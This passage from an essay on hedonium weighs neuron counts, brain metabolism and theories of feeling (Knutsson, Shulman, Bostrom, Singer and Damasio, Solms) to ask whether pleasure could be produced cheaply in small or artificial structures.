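Hedonium would have to produce a lot of pleasure for the resources it uses, and a neuron count measures only the resources. The cortex might make pleasure stronger or longer. Aboitiz suggests that the midbrain supports only brief moments of experience, in which case the cortex could make pleasure last longer. Hotspots in the rat's cortex strengthen reactions to sugar, which may be evidence that the cortex also makes pleasure stronger.

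The human subcortex has 0.7 billion neurons, and the subcortex and cortex together have 17 billion. The subcortex alone therefore gives more pleasure per neuron if it can produce more than about 4 percent (0.7 ÷ 17) of the pleasure that the two produce together. If the boy feels a twentieth as much joy as another child, he gets slightly more of it per neuron, and if he feels a thirtieth as much, he gets less. For a rat the threshold is about half (30 ÷ 61).

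Nobody knows whether the true figures are above or below these thresholds. The cortex might even reduce some feelings, as Feinstein and colleagues suggested to explain why Roger felt pain more strongly than most people.

We may not even be able to say what the true figures would measure. In a reply to Shulman's essay, Knutsson (2017) asks what a unit of pleasure is supposed to be, and compares Shulman's question to asking whether fear or pride takes more energy to produce. We could name the units "fearons" and "pridons" and still not know how much fear makes one fearon. One proposal is to count the smallest differences in pleasure that someone can notice. Knutsson answers that a machine designed to produce as many such differences as possible might not have more pleasure, in any morally relevant sense, than a person who notices fewer of them.

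He criticizes comparisons between pleasure and pain, but his argument also applies to comparisons between brains. The calculation of 4 percent assumes that the boy's joy is some fraction of another child's, and nobody has a scale for measuring either. Rough comparisons within one person still make sense, such as saying that a toothache is worse than an itch. Comparing the enjoyment of a person, a rat and a computer is much harder to justify.

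Knutsson also separates the amount of pleasure from its intensity. Someone who wanted the greatest total pleasure would choose whichever hardware produced it, whether as a few intense pleasures or a vast number of mild ones. He adds that Shulman's comparison per unit of energy leaves out the cost of designing and building the hardware. For hedonium, this could be the largest cost, since nobody knows how to design a structure that feels anything.

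Shulman and Bostrom ask how well-being grows with the size of a mind. If it grows more slowly than the resources the mind uses, the best use of resources would be huge numbers of tiny minds, and the world's insects might already have a greater total capacity for well-being than all of humanity. If it grows faster, the best use would be a few giant minds. They think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient. If giant minds are the most efficient, the cheapness argument fails even if premise 1 is true, because a small structure could feel pleasure but a large one would produce more with the same resources.

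*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* finds that the paper it responds to conflates two claims. One is that a single digital mind could be better than any person at turning resources into its own well-being. The other is that digital minds could be so numerous that their combined well-being would outweigh ours. Subcortical pleasure that needs few resources would support the second claim more directly, since many small feeling structures could run on the resources that one human brain uses.

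### Few neurons, much chemistry

Using neuron counts to estimate energy use also assumes that each neuron uses about the same amount. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* compares glucose use with neuron numbers in six species of rodents and primates, and reports about the same average use per neuron across them. This makes a neuron count a reasonable first guess at energy use, but the average is over whole brains, which contain several very different kinds of cell.

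The human subcortex, meaning the brain outside the cortex and cerebellum, has 0.8 percent of the brain's neurons but, at about 118 grams, 8 percent of its weight. It has about 6,000 neurons per milligram, against about 21,000 in the grey matter of the cortex. Part of the difference arises because the first figure includes white matter and the second does not. The rest suggests that each subcortical neuron has more wiring and supporting tissue than a cortical one. The whole brain has about 120 times as many neurons as the subcortex but weighs about 13 times as much.

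The number of neurons also doesn't show how much computing they do. An elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but 97.5 percent of them are in its cerebellum, where most are tiny. A single brainstem cell that releases serotonin or noradrenaline may influence large areas of the brain, and its effect depends on which receptors the receiving cells have. If feeling depends on these effects, a simulation of the subcortex would have to include them, and simulating a few hundred million complicated cells could take more computing power than simulating several billion simple ones.

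Singer and Damasio's theory that bodily feeling depends on slow, partly chemical signalling makes this problem worse for hedonium. If they mean that feeling needs the kind of information these signals carry, a computer could still reproduce that information, but it would need more computation to track changing concentrations along each fibre instead of counting pulses. Bostrom's coarse simulation might leave out the detail that feeling depends on. If they mean that feeling needs the chemistry itself, no simulation would feel anything, however detailed. Hedonium would then have to be closer to living tissue, which needs food, oxygen and waste removal.

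Neither reading has much experimental support, but Singer and Damasio's theory is still a reason to doubt that a silicon copy of the subcortex would feel pleasure, because all the evidence for premise 1 comes from brains in which that chemistry was active.

Solms intends to find out whether feeling can be engineered. In his 2021 book *The Hidden Spring*, he proposed building an artificial agent that has needs of its own and must meet them in an unpredictable environment, guided by the kind of uncertainty his equations describe. He wrote that if the agent seemed to be conscious, he would switch it off. The plan follows from his theory, in which feeling depends on the pattern of regulation, whatever the material. It is harder to reconcile with his 2026 article with Sal-Sarria and Turnbull, which explains how the brainstem generates feeling using Singer and Damasio's contrast between the "digital"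 signals of the cortex and the "analogue" ones of the feeling brainstem. The two positions are compatible only if an artificial agent can reproduce whatever matters about the analogue signals.

No published result appears to show that such an agent feels anything. An agent that balanced hunger against fatigue and sought out places where it had done well would behave much as the theory predicts, but a program might do the same without feeling anything. If an agent with a few dozen simulated needs did feel, felt pleasure would need less machinery than one would expect from any of the neuron counts. To show that it did, Solms would need a test that does not rely on behaviour alone. The lack of such a test has also kept the boy's laughter in dispute.
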